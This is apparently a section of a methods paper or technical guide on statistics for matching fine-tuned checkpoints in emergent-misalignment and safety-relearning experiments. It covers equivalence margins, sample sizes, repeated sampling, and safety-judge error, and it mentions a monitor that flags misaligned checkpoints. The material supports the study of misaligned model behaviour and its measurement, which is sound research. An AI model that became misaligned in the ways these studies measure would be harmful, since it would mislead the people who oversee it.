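The sample sizes that Huang and colleagues use limit what a perfect measured match can show. With 1,000 completions for each model, identical safety rates of 50% show equivalence only for margins above 3.7 percentage points. For safety rates of 90%, the limit is 2.2 points. With 44 completions each and misalignment rates near 5%, the limit is about 8 points, a margin that would allow the checkpoint's true rate to be 13% against a baseline of 5%. The normal approximation is poor in this last case, but an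 interval based on draws from the two Beta distributions gives nearly the same limit.

An experimenter with a small evaluation can still report that limit. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, gives the tightest margin at which both one-sided tests would reject, instead of choosing a margin and announcing a pass. For a matched checkpoint, this is the measured gap plus 1.645 standard errors. Readers can then compare the figure with whatever margin they think appropriate. If a misalignment match is off by one answer in 44, the figure would be about ten percentage points.

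### Why "no significant difference" is not a match

A test may find no significant difference between two models because there is no meaningful difference, or because the sample is too small or too variable to detect one (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026, *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*). A non-significant result is therefore not enough to show that the models are equivalent, though it is commonly used that way.

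In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) select checkpoints by a rule of this type. They trained two versions of each of 12 open models, one on insecure code and one, for comparison, on secure code. At intervals during training, each version completed 240 unfinished sentences about topics such as deception and power. It completed every sentence three times, and a judge scored each of its 720 completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. For each model, they took the latest checkpoint at which the difference in scores between the two versions had a p-value of at least 0.05 and called it safe. By that point, the models had on average learned 93% of the insecure coding task.

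The p-value can mislead, as their results from the end of training show. In one training run, the insecure version of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base scored 1.34 points below the secure version, with a p-value of 0.205. For Qwen3-235B, the difference was only 1.02 points, but the p-value was below 0.001. The selection rule would count the larger gap as safe but not the smaller one, because the larger gap was more uncertain.

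The rule is also easier to pass when the evaluation is weak, because with fewer completions, fewer differences reach significance and later checkpoints qualify as safe. Suppose an experimenter used it to match misalignment rates on 44 prompts, and the base model gave 2 misaligned answers (5%). The rule would accept a checkpoint with 7 (16%), since a standard test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.08.

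Schreiber and Goldstein have much larger samples than that, and for some runs they have more evidence than a p-value. In one DeepSeek-V3.1 run, the measured difference stays near zero until the safe checkpoint at step 8 and then grows sharply. But to establish that such a checkpoint is as aligned as its secure counterpart, they would need to state how many points of difference are negligible and show that the confidence interval excludes any larger difference.

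The opposite mistake is to reject a good match because the difference is statistically significant. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, tested 12 models for equivalence between the two languages with a margin of 10 percentage points. On 900 matched pairs, four models showed a significant difference, but none of those differences exceeded 4.8 points, and all 12 models passed the equivalence test. With a large enough sample, almost any difference is statistically significant, including one too small to visibly affect Stage 3.

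### How many completions a margin requires

The experimenter would like a checkpoint that truly equals the baseline to have a good chance of passing, conventionally 80%. Both one-sided tests must reject, so the measured gap must avoid falling too far on either side. Allowing a 10% risk on each side adds 1.282 standard errors to the 1.645 that the tests require. The margin must therefore be 2.93 standard errors of the gap, and solving for the number of completions per model gives

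$$n = 2p(1-p)\left(\frac{1.645 + 1.282}{m}\right)^2.$$

| Margin | Rate 5% | Rate 50% | Rate 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 32,500 | 171,000 | 61,700 |
| 0.02 | 2,030 | 10,700 | 3,850 |
| 0.03 | 900 | 4,760 | 1,710 |
| 0.05 | 330 | 1,710 | 620 |

If the published tolerances were margins, the misalignment match would require about 900 completions from each model at a misalignment rate of 5%, about twenty times the number available from one answer per prompt. The safety match would require over 60,000 at a safety rate of 90%. The misalignment metric is closer to having enough completions, despite its smaller evaluation set, because the safety tolerance is tighter and the number required rises with the inverse square of the margin.

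*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) also shows that smaller margins require more test questions, in this case for models stored at lower numerical precision to save memory. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, it takes 2,164 questions to show that a typical compressed model matches the original within 2 percentage points, and 8,656 to show a match within 1 point. Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and none stated a numerical margin in advance.

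Singh's formula uses 0.842 where the one above uses 1.282, which reduces every sample size by 28%, from 900 completions to 650 for the misalignment match. But 0.842 allows a 20% risk of failing on each side, so two truly equal models would pass only about 60% of the time, not the 80% that Singh states.

Pairing the prompts can reduce the required sample. The share of prompts on which the two models' labels differ then replaces $2p(1-p)$. If two models with safety rates of 50% differ on a quarter of the prompts, the required sample is half as large. Singh finds that pairing typically makes it four times smaller, but for compressed models compared with their originals, which are nearly the same model. Checkpoints that have gone through two further stages of training and sample their answers at temperature 1.0 will probably disagree more often.

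All these figures assume a true gap of zero, but a checkpoint will rarely be that close because training moves the score in steps. If the true gap in the misalignment rate is 0.015, half the margin, the number of completions required rises from 900 to about 2,600. The experimenter should therefore plan for some true gap.

### Choosing the margin

Statistics cannot determine the margin. In *Equivalence Tests*, a guide for psychologists, Lakens (2017) derives it from the smallest effect of interest and recommends specifying it in advance. For a matched start, the effect of interest is the effect on Stage 3.

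Models A and B both start at a safety rate of 0.45 and reach 0.90 after 60 and 90 steps, respectively. If B improves steadily, it gains 0.005 per step, so starting 0.015 higher would save it three steps, a tenth of the difference between the models. An experimenter who can accept a head start that explains up to a tenth of the result would set the margin at 0.015. A pilot experiment can replace the assumption of steady progress by starting Stage 3 from several neighbouring Stage 2 checkpoints of one run and measuring how much the number of steps changes with the starting score.

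The relevant gap is between models A and B. If each model may be one misaligned answer away from the baseline, A and B can start two answers apart, with one above the baseline and the other below. The experimenter should therefore apply the margin to the gap between A and B, and also to each model's gap from the baseline if the experiment also compares relearning with first learning.

A margin derived from the outcome may need to be smaller for the misalignment rate than for the safety rate, although the misalignment rate has the larger tolerance. In the simplified form used earlier, the speed of learning depends partly on the product $S(1-S)$. A rise from 0.05 to 0.08 increases this product by 55%. A rise from 0.90 to 0.905 reduces it by 4%, and a rise from 0.50 to 0.505 hardly changes it. The real effect on training speed could be different, but three percentage points could easily matter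 more near zero than in the middle of the range.

#### Variation between training seeds

A margin is too strict if it rejects the ordinary variation between runs that differ only in their random seeds. Zhou discovered this only after planning to require that two models with different training histories give nearly the same distribution of answers before relearning. The planned margin was 0.03 on the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The smallest distance Zhou could reach without damaging the model was about 0.042, which at first looked like a failure of the training. But models with the same history and different seeds were never closer than 0.040 on average, so the margin would have rejected even those, and Zhou dropped the claim of equivalence.

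The variation between seeds gave Zhou a lower bound on a usable margin. It did not show that a difference of 0.040 was harmless.

For a safety rate or misalignment rate, even the lower bound is less firm. A Jensen–Shannon distance is positive whenever two models differ, and a different seed is enough to make them differ. The gap between two scores, however, can be positive or negative, and the experimenter can bring it close to zero by choosing another checkpoint. Variation between seeds is more useful here for measuring how much Stage 3 results differ by chance. If runs that differ only in seed need anywhere from 55 to 65 steps to relearn, a starting gap that changes this by one step is not a serious concern.

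The measured variation in scores between seeds includes sampling error, which should be subtracted before setting a tolerance. Suppose several runs have safety rates near 50% at the same step, each measured on 1,000 prompts, and the standard deviation between runs is 0.025. The sampling error of each rate is 0.016, so the true rates have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.025^2 - 0.016^2}$, or about 0.019.

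*Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) illustrates how much can depend on the margin and how large seed effects can be. It compares ten pairs of language models that differ in how they route text through their components. Five pairs were equivalent with a margin of 0.02 on the training loss, and all ten were with a margin of 0.03. Two seeds of one design differed significantly, by 0.013, so a test for any difference would have separated two models with the same design.

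#### Calibration data

An experimenter can also set a threshold using runs that are excluded from the final comparison. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* used 624 calibration checkpoints to set the 6% limit above which it labels a checkpoint dangerous. The researchers trained a monitor to predict the misalignment rate from a model's internal activity, using two seeds for training and the third for testing, and rotated the seeds so that each was tested once. They then compared thresholds from 1% to 20% using a score that gives more weight to avoiding false alarms than to catching dangerous checkpoints. Thresholds of 5% and 6% scored almost the same (93.6% and 93.4%), but the monitor missed 16.0% of dangerous checkpoints at 5% and only 8.4% at 6%. They chose 6% without consulting the test datasets.

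This procedure protects against picking the threshold that makes the final results look best. But it chooses the threshold by how well the monitor can sort checkpoints, not by how much misalignment matters. The 6% figure is also a limit on the misalignment rate itself, not on a gap between two rates. To apply the idea to matching, the experimenter would set aside a few complete three-stage runs, measure how starting gaps affect relearning in them, and fix the margin before looking at the remaining runs.

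#### Conventions from statistical matching

Researchers who study medical treatments without a randomised trial often pair treated and untreated patients with similar propensity scores. A propensity score is a patient's probability of receiving the treatment, given characteristics such as age and income. The caliper is the largest difference in scores allowed within a pair. *Optimal caliper widths for propensity-score matching* (Austin, 2010) used simulations to find the best caliper. According to *An Introductory Tutorial on Propensity Score Matching in RStudio*, a common recommendation is 0.2 standard deviations of the logit (the logarithm of the odds) of the propensity score.

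*The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses a similar figure, treating translation scores within 3 points out of 100 as equivalent. Part of the justification is that 3 points is about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores. The paper also reports results for margins of 5 and 7 points to show whether the conclusion depends on the choice of margin.

These standard deviations measure how much patients or translations differ from one another. Unlike standard errors, they do not shrink as the sample grows. The closest counterpart to the spread of patients is the spread of scores among unmatched runs. If the Stage 2 runs would start Stage 3 with safety rates that have a standard deviation of 0.10 without matching, a fifth of that is 0.02. The standard deviation of single yes/no labels would give a far looser tolerance than is sensible, because a fifth of it is 0.10 at a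 safety rate of 50%.

Even then, the convention transfers poorly to fine-tuning experiments. A medical study may have hundreds of pairs, so small mismatches in both directions largely cancel, and a narrower caliper would force researchers to discard patients. A fine-tuning experiment may have only three seeds for each length of Stage 1, so one bad match affects the result much more, and the experimenter can usually try another step of the same run instead of discarding the run. The logit scale can still be useful because it treats a move from 5% to 8% as about nine times as large as a move from 90% to 90.5%, and the outcome might respond in a similar way.

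#### When to fix the margin

If a margin is chosen after the results are known, it is easy to make it wide enough for the test to pass. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on models' internal activity, reports an equivalence test with a margin of 7 percentage points, which a reviewer had suggested. All five intervals fell within that margin, but the paper calls the analysis exploratory because the margin was chosen after the main results and no one had independently established that a 7-point difference was negligible.

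Statisticians are working on ways to relax this requirement. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) uses e-values, a measure of evidence that can replace p-values, to derive margins from the data while keeping the error guarantees. For most matching experiments, it is simpler to write down the margin before Stage 3 begins.

### A short procedure

1. Choose the largest starting gap that would leave the Stage 3 conclusion intact, using a pilot run if possible, and record it as the margin $m$.
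2. Estimate the baseline rate and look up the number of completions. For a misalignment rate of 5% and a margin of 0.03, plan for at least 900 from each model, which with 44 prompts means sampling each prompt about 20 times.
3. Search the Stage 2 run with a smaller evaluation and a tolerance of about one standard error of the gap. This only produces a candidate, and repeated looks at many checkpoints make its measured score less trustworthy.
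4. Collect the full number of completions afresh for the candidate and for the model it must match. Accept the match if the measured gap is below $m - 1.645\,\mathrm{SE}_{\text{gap}}$. In the example this is 0.013, or at most 11 misaligned answers of difference in 900.
5. If the budget does not reach that far, report the measured gap plus $1.645\,\mathrm{SE}_{\text{gap}}$ as the tightest margin that the data support, and ask whether a head start of that size could explain the Stage 3 result.

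## How to get enough precision from a small prompt set

A set of 44 prompts does not limit an evaluation to 44 completions. Because sampled answers vary, the experimenter can ask each question many times and use the share of misaligned answers as that prompt's score. Suppose there are $n$ prompts with $K$ completions each, and $x_i$ is again the probability that a completion to prompt $i$ gets a yes. In Miller's analysis, the variance of the measured rate is

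$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat S) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x_i) + \frac{\mathrm{E}[x_i(1-x_i)]}{K}\right).$$

Repeated sampling divides the completion variance, $\mathrm{E}[x_i(1-x_i)]$, by $K$ but leaves the prompt variance, $\mathrm{Var}(x_i)$, unchanged.

In Miller's example, $x_i$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the completion variance is twice the prompt variance. The total variance with $K$ completions per prompt is then $(1+2/K)/3$ times the variance with one. Two completions per prompt reduce it by a third, four by a half and six by five ninths. No number of completions can reduce it by more than two thirds. Miller advises raising $K$ until the completion variance divided by $K$ is much smaller than the prompt variance.

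That limit applies when the 44 prompts represent a wider population. If the experimenter only needs the models to match on these 44 prompts, the choice of prompts adds no error, so the prompt variance drops out of the formula. The remaining variance shrinks in proportion to $1/K$, so sampling more completions can make the error as small as the budget allows.

### The budget for 44 prompts

At a misalignment rate of 5%, a margin of 0.03 requires about 900 completions from each model. With 44 prompts, that means 21 completions per prompt, or 924 per model. For a match on the fixed prompts, this margin never requires more than 21, because that figure is based on every prompt having the same 5% risk, and uneven risk lowers the completion variance. For example, if four prompts produce a misaligned answer 55% of the time and the other 40 never do, the overall rate is still 5%, but the completion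 variance falls from 0.0475 to 0.0225, and 10 completions per prompt are enough.

The same example shows how differently the error behaves for the wider population. The prompt variance is 0.025, and the standard errors for one model, in percentage points, are:

| Completions per prompt | Total completions | Error on these 44 prompts | Error for the wider population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
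| 5 | 220 | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 440 | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| 21 | 924 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 4,400 | 0.2 | 2.4 |

Going from 10 completions to 100 costs nearly 4,000 more answers and improves the population estimate by less than a tenth of a point.

Matching depends on the gap between two models, which can be estimated more or less precisely than the table indicates. When both models answer the same prompts, the prompt variance of the gap is the variance of the difference between their $x_i$. If the checkpoint and the base model are at risk on the same four prompts, to the same degree, that difference is zero on every prompt, so more completions also make the estimated gap for the wider population more precise. If each model is instead at risk on four prompts where the other is not, the gap has a standard error of at least 3.5 points, however many completions are sampled. Showing equivalence within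 0.03 would then take about 540 prompts with 21 completions each, or about 950 prompts with one completion each. The second plan needs less than a tenth as many completions in total.

Repeated sampling also shows which of these situations applies. If each prompt has only one answer, we learn very little when each model gives two misaligned answers on different prompts. With 21 answers per prompt, we can easily distinguish a prompt that produces misaligned answers half the time from one that never does.

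A study with four lengths of Stage 1 and three seeds has twelve checkpoints to confirm. Sampling 21 completions per prompt from each checkpoint and from one shared baseline takes about 12,000 completions. Sampling the baseline more heavily, with 46 completions per prompt and 14 for each checkpoint, reduces the total to about 9,400 and keeps comparisons with the baseline at least as precise. Comparisons between two checkpoints still need 21 completions per prompt from each to meet the same margin.

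### Why repeated answers are not independent

In the example with four risky prompts, the standard error is 0.5 percentage points for a match on the fixed prompts and 2.4 points for the wider population. Putting all 924 answers into the simple formula gives 0.7 points, which is too large for the match and far too small for the wider population.

The population error is so large because another draw of 44 prompts could easily contain two risky ones, giving a true rate of 2.5% on that set, or six, giving 7.5%. Asking the original questions 21 times each does not show how common risky prompts are. The 924 answers estimate the population rate only about as precisely as single answers to 80 different prompts would. Miller makes the general point that a standard error pooled over all the answers wrongly treats them as independent draws.

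The remedy is to average the answers to each prompt first. Write $\hat x_i$ for the share of misaligned answers to prompt $i$. For the wider population, the standard error comes from the spread of these 44 averages:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{population}} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (\hat x_i - \hat S)^2}{n(n-1)}}.$$

For the fixed prompts, it comes from the variation within each prompt:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{fixed}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_i \frac{\hat x_i(1-\hat x_i)}{K-1}}.$$

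The fixed-prompt formula needs at least two completions per prompt, because a single answer doesn't show how much the answers to that prompt vary. For a gap between two models, the experimenter applies the population formula to the 44 differences between their per-prompt averages. With the fixed-prompt formula, the experimenter adds the two models' squared standard errors to get the squared standard error of the gap. When only a few prompts produce unsafe or misaligned answers, the population formula's result is uncertain because it depends on those few.

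Averaging by prompt also helps when a study discards incoherent answers. A prompt that often produces incoherent answers has fewer left to score, so it would count for less in a pooled rate. Wang and colleagues avoid this by sampling again whenever an answer is incoherent. Their score therefore describes only the model's coherent answers, and it may not show that one checkpoint needs many more attempts than another to produce them.

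### How many completions recent studies use

Studies of emergent misalignment differ by a factor of 100 in how often they ask each question. All three studies in this table sample at temperature 1.0:

| Study | Questions | Answers per question | Answers per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* | 72 | 1 | 72 |
| *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* | 72, plus deception questions | 100 | 7,200, plus deception answers |
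| *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* | 3,202 | 10 | up to about 32,000 |

The first two studies use the same 72 questions. At a misalignment rate of 5%, the standard error on these fixed questions is up to 2.6 percentage points with one answer per question and up to 0.26 points with 100.

The monitoring study samples only one answer per question because its main experiments evaluate 1,092 checkpoints. That already produces about 79,000 answers, each graded in two separate calls to GPT-4o, and 100 answers per question would produce nearly eight million. The study uses the measured rates to train a monitor on many checkpoints at once, so some of the noise in individual rates averages out. The noise does not average out this way for an experimenter who starts Stage 3 from a single checkpoint.

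Sparse sampling still makes it hard to classify checkpoints near the study's 6% danger threshold. In one test on new training data, the monitor missed six dangerous checkpoints, all with measured rates between 6.06% and 8.33%. Because these rates are so close to the threshold, some of the misses may be errors in the measured rate rather than in the monitor. The study also excluded refusals, code and incoherent answers, and used an exclusion rate of about 20% as a guide when choosing learning rates. If 20% of 72 answers are excluded, about 58 remain, and each one moves the rate by 1.7 points.

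The sycophancy study collects 100 answers per question, so its results for those questions are very precise. Its error bars come from resampling the responses 500 times. They don't reflect how much the results would change with different questions, so they don't measure uncertainty about misalignment in general.

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) put more emphasis on the number of questions. They criticise the small question sets common in this field, which range from fewer than ten questions to about fifty, because the measured rate then depends heavily on which questions are in the set. Their benchmark has roughly 400 items for each of eight behaviours, such as deception and sycophancy. For each fine-tuned model, they remove the items that belong to the subject of its training data. They then drop any behaviour with fewer than 100 items left as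 too noisy, even though 99 items would still supply 990 answers. By that standard, 44 prompts are too few for a general claim, however many completions each one gets.

Ten answers per question is sensible for such a benchmark. In Miller's uniform example, it achieves nine tenths of the maximum variance reduction possible from repeated sampling. That limit doesn't apply to a match on 44 fixed prompts, where 21 or even 100 answers per prompt can be worthwhile.

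### Adding prompts

Whether to buy new prompts or more completions depends on their relative cost. If adding a prompt costs as much as $c$ completions, the cheapest way to reach a given precision for the wider population uses

$$K = \sqrt{c \times \frac{\text{completion variance}}{\text{prompt variance}}}$$

completions per prompt. For the four-prompt example, with new prompts that each cost as much as 100 completions to write and check, this gives 9 or 10. When prompts are free, as they nearly are for BeaverTails, one completion per prompt is best. A safety rate measured on 1,000 prompts once each is more informative about harmful requests in general than one measured on 100 prompts ten times each.

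New prompts also change the score. If the experimenter doubles the misalignment set by adding 44 innocuous questions that no model answers badly, a rate of 5% becomes 2.5%, and a true gap of 0.03 between two models becomes 0.015. Neither model has changed, so the experimenter would have to halve the margin as well. Even with well-chosen additions, the experimenter has to measure the baseline again on the new set, and the rates are no longer comparable with published results on the original 44 prompts. Rewordings of existing prompts take less work to write than new questions but add less precision.

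A larger question set does not guarantee a steadier score during training. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann et al., 2025) studied how much benchmark scores fluctuate from one checkpoint to the next, using random samples of different sizes from six benchmarks. For some benchmarks, adding questions beyond about 1,000 brought diminishing returns. AutoBencher, which has more than 30,000 machine-written multiple-choice questions, fluctuated more than a 300-question sample of ARC Easy, a set of school science questions. Part of this fluctuation is real change in the model, which adding questions cannot average out.

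### Continuous scores

A graded score keeps information that a yes/no label discards, and it can be less noisy. For scores between 0 and 1 with an average of $p$, the variance is at most $p(1-p)$, a maximum reached only when every score is 0 or 1. Huang and colleagues use such a score in a third version of their experiment, in which they train models towards positive or negative film reviews. A sentiment classifier gives each generated text a probability of being positive, and they average these probabilities.

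When the answer is a single word or letter, the experimenter can use the model's probabilities instead of sampling answers. In a multiple-choice test, the model's probability for the correct option is exactly the $x_i$ that repeated sampling would estimate. Miller recommends using it wherever possible because it removes the completion variance, which is two thirds of the total variance in the uniform example. This doesn't work for misaligned answers, which can take too many forms for anyone to add up their probabilities.

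The nearest substitute is to measure the probability the model assigns to a fixed set of written answers. Heineman and colleagues did this for benchmarks with known correct answers, using bits per byte, which is the answer's negative log probability divided by its length in bytes. They compared the spread of scores between models with the fluctuation between checkpoints of a single model. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, the ratio of spread to fluctuation rose from 2.0 with the usual pass/fail score to 41.8 with bits per byte. Across all 30 benchmarks, the ratio for the average score rose from 10.0 to 31.5.

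For matching, an experimenter could write one aligned and one misaligned answer to each of the 44 prompts and track how the relative probability the model assigns to them changes. This would take little compute and give a smooth curve, but it wouldn't measure the misalignment rate. Stage 2 could make the written answers less probable just by changing the model's style. Two models could also assign the same relative probabilities to the written answers and still differ in how often they generate misaligned answers.

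In relearning experiments, matching checkpoints on the probabilities of particular responses might remove part of the effect under study. Huang and colleagues attribute faster relearning to traces that Stage 1 leaves in the model's distribution of responses even after the score has returned to baseline, and matching on probabilities might select the checkpoints where those traces are weakest. It is safer to match on the sampled rate and also report the matched models' response probabilities.

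Judges can also produce continuous scores. Domingues and colleagues ask a judge for a number from 0 to 100, then average the possible numbers, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, so the score doesn't depend on which number is sampled. This removes some randomness from the grading, but the model's own answers vary as much as before. Domingues and colleagues then count scores below 30 as misaligned, which makes the result yes or no again. Averaging the 0–100 scores across answers would avoid the cut-off, but many slightly worse answers could then lower the average as much as a few terrible ones.

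### Averaging neighbouring checkpoints

A search through Stage 2 measures several checkpoints in a row, and averaging the results from neighbouring checkpoints reduces the noise without further measurements. At a rate of 5%, averaging three checkpoints with 44 answers each lowers the standard error by a factor of $\sqrt 3$, from 3.3 to 1.9 points.

Heineman and colleagues provide the best evidence that such averaging can help. Over the last 30 checkpoints of a model with about a billion parameters, accuracy on ARC Challenge, a harder set of science questions, varied over a range of 1.7 percentage points. To compare this fluctuation with other kinds of noise, they trained ten models that differed only in their random starting weights and ten that differed only in the order of the training data. Benchmarks that fluctuated more between late checkpoints also varied more between these models,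 with $R^2$ values of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order.

They then averaged each model's scores over its last few checkpoints instead of using only the final one. The task was to predict from small models which of two training datasets would produce the better large model. For the average score over all 30 benchmarks, this raised the share of correct predictions from 68.9% to 71.3%. The gain is modest, and it was measured at the end of pretraining, where scores change slowly.

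Averaging over several checkpoints is much less suitable in Stage 2, because an average taken while the score is still changing isn't accurate for any of them. Huang and colleagues report that the misalignment rate drops steeply within a few steps when they retrain a misaligned model on benign data. Wang and colleagues found that 200 benign examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code.

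Suppose the true misalignment rates at three successive checkpoints are 40%, 20% and 10%. Their average is 23.3%, which is 3.3 points too high for the middle checkpoint and 13.3 points too high for the last. If the rate fell in a straight line, an average centred on the middle checkpoint would be correct, but an average of the current checkpoint and earlier ones would still be too high. For example, if the rate fell by 2 points per checkpoint, an average over the latest five would be 4 points too high. Sampling more completions at each checkpoint would not reduce this bias.

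Stage 3 starts from a single saved checkpoint, so averaging that checkpoint's score with its neighbours' can mislead even where the score has levelled off. If the checkpoint is 1 point above the local trend, Stage 3 really does start 1 point above it, and the average hides this. Sampling three completions per prompt from the candidate checkpoint would be better, because it uses the same 132 answers as the three-checkpoint example and gives the same standard error without the bias. Neighbouring measurements can still help decide which checkpoint to test, for instance by fitting a curve through them, but they cannot replace a direct measurement of the chosen checkpoint.

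### Lowering the temperature

At temperature 0, the measured rate hardly changes between evaluations, but this precision is misleading for matching. A model with a 5% chance of giving a misaligned answer to each prompt would score close to 0% at temperature 0, because its most probable answer to each prompt is likely to be aligned. A model with a 30% chance on each prompt could get the same score. The experimenter would then treat the two models as matched and start Stage 3 from very different rates.

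Miller gives an example where a lower temperature shifts the score the other way. Suppose a model's chances of answering each of a set of true/false questions correctly are spread evenly between one third and 1. The average score at temperature 1 is two thirds. At temperature 0, the model correctly answers every question where its chance was above one half, so the score rises to three quarters. The prompt variance also rises about fivefold, from 1/27 to 3/16. Intermediate temperatures distort the score in the same way, but less.

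A lower temperature is appropriate only if it is the setting the experimenter wants to study.

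## Judge errors that more samples do not remove

The calculations so far treat every label as correct. Huang and colleagues distinguish sampling error from judge error, which is the gap between the judge's standard for an acceptable response and a human's. Collecting more completions does not reduce judge error, so a tolerance based on sampling error is valid only if the judge makes the same errors on both models.

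### Sensitivity and specificity

A judge looking for misaligned answers can miss a misaligned answer or flag an aligned one. Its sensitivity, $q_1$, is the share of misaligned answers that it flags. Its specificity, $q_0$, is the share of aligned answers that it does not flag. If the true misalignment rate is $p$, the measured rate $r$ includes the misaligned answers that the judge catches and the aligned ones that it flags by mistake:

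$$r = q_1\,p + (1-q_0)(1-p).$$

Solving for $p$ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

$$p = \frac{r + q_0 - 1}{q_1 + q_0 - 1}.$$

The denominator is the Youden index, $Y$. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose flags are unrelated to the truth.

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) measured these error rates for ShieldGemma-9B, the judge that Huang and colleagues use. The test used 100 responses, half of them harmful according to a majority of three human annotators. ShieldGemma-9B missed 50% of the harmful responses and flagged 10% of the harmless ones, so $Y$ is 0.4 and the measured unsafe rate is $0.10 + 0.40p$. The measured safety rate would therefore range only from 90%, for a model that never gave a harmful response, down to 50%, for one that always did.

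If the judge's error rates are the same for both models, equal measured rates still mean equal true rates, apart from sampling error. But the judge shrinks every gap to $Y$ times its true size, so a measured gap of 0.03 corresponds to a true gap of 0.075. Showing equivalence within a true margin of 0.03 at a true rate of 5% would take about 12,600 completions per model instead of 900. A larger sample can compensate for a weak judge in this case, but not when the judge's error rates differ between the models.

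### How style can create a match

Eiras and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the 100 responses in other styles. New human labels agreed with the old ones at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting barely changed which responses were harmful. But when the responses read like stories, ShieldGemma missed 70% of the harmful ones and flagged only 4% of the harmless ones.

Suppose the judge makes the same errors on misaligned answers. Model A writes plainly, so its measured rate is $0.10 + 0.40p$, where $p$ is its true rate. Model B tends to tell stories, so its measured rate is $0.04 + 0.26p$. If both have a measured misalignment rate of 14%, A's true rate is 10% and B's is 38%. The measured rates would still match with a million completions from each model. The same errors can also make models with equal true rates fail to match. If both had a true rate of 10%, A's measured rate would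 be 14% and B's would be 6.6%, and the gap of 0.074 would exceed the tolerance of 0.03.

Differences in style are likely in the three-stage safety experiment. The safe responses in Stages 1 and 3 come from Qwen3-8B, while Stage 2 uses the original unsafe responses from BeaverTails. The baseline model has trained on neither. A longer Stage 1 may also leave more of Qwen's style in the matched checkpoints. Huang and colleagues found that these checkpoints still gave the Stage 1 responses a higher probability than the base model did, and the difference was generally larger after a longer Stage 1. If that style causes judge errors, the hidden starting gap would grow with the length of Stage 1, which is the variable under test.

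A judge's errors depend on the content of a response as well as its style. Domingues and colleagues found that models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate can differ greatly in which behaviours produce it. A judge that recognises dangerous advice more reliably than deception would have a different sensitivity for models that differ in their mix of the two.

Other studies give reason to doubt that judge errors cancel out. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) warns that judges validated on one model's responses are less accurate on other models' responses. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a group of judges labelled 16.4% of hazardous responses safe and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. The benchmark compares every system with a fixed reference to cancel some of this error, but according to its documentation, the error may vary between systems and types of hazard.

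### False alarms near zero

When misalignment is rare, almost every answer is an opportunity for a false alarm. Take a judge that catches 90% of misaligned answers and wrongly flags 4% of aligned ones. For a model with a true rate of 1%, the measured rate is

$$0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.04 \times 0.99 = 4.9\%,$$

and fewer than one in five of the flagged answers is really misaligned. If the true rate triples to 3%, the measured rate rises only to 6.6%. On 44 prompts, that is a difference of less than one answer.

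A small difference in the judge's specificity between models can break or create a match. Suppose neither of two models ever gives a misaligned answer, but the judge flags 4% of one model's answers and 7% of the other's. The measured gap is then 3 points, equal to the published tolerance.

The correction can also give impossible results at such low rates. If this judge flags one answer in 44, or 2.3%, the corrected rate is −2%. Even with a perfectly aligned model, this judge would be expected to flag more than one answer in 44 by mistake, so the data cannot distinguish a low rate from zero.

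### Is ShieldGemma's error small?

In the test by Eiras and colleagues, ShieldGemma-9B had an accuracy of 70%, the lowest of four safety judges. The others scored between 83% and 93%. The published measurements do not support Huang and colleagues' claim that the error of ShieldGemma-9B is "known to be small".

*GuardReasoner* (2025) compares many judges on five sets of responses, including 3,021 from BeaverTails, the dataset behind the safety rate. It scores each judge by F1, which combines the share of its flags that are correct with the share of harmful responses it catches. ShieldGemma-9B scored 63.6% on BeaverTails, compared with 78.6% for GPT-4o and 89.9% for the best judge. For example, a judge would score 63.6% if 90% of its flags were correct and it caught 49% of the harmful responses. On another set, WildGuardTest, ShieldGemma-9B scored 47.0%.

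Its developers report better figures. *ShieldGemma* (2024), the report by the Google team that built the judge, gives an F1 score of 0.753 on the team's test set of responses, using the best cut-off for that set, compared with 0.713 for GPT-4. ShieldGemma was therefore a competitive judge for 2024, but its error was still large compared with a tolerance of half a percentage point.

None of these figures is the exact error in the matching experiment. Eiras and colleagues measured the miss rate on only 50 harmful responses, so it has a standard error of 7 percentage points. ShieldGemma's developers trained it to check one policy at a time, but Huang and colleagues put five in one prompt, including one on private data, a harm type that was not in its training. For the misalignment rate, Huang and colleagues ask ShieldGemma for a grade from 1 to 5, but it was trained to answer Yes or No, so its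 accuracy at grading could be quite different.

Judges of similar size can also make errors that overall agreement does not reveal. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) tested judges of 7 to 9 billion parameters on attempts to make models comply with harmful requests. A judge could agree with a frontier model on nearly 80% of the responses and still under-report successful attempts by a factor of more than 20, because most responses were refusals, which are easy to label.

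### Correcting the measured rate

To use the correction, the experimenter has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from answers that people have labelled. These estimates add their own error. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include it in the standard error of the corrected rate:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{Y}\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{N} + \frac{(1-p)^2 q_0(1-q_0)}{n_0} + \frac{p^2 q_1(1-q_1)}{n_1}}.$$

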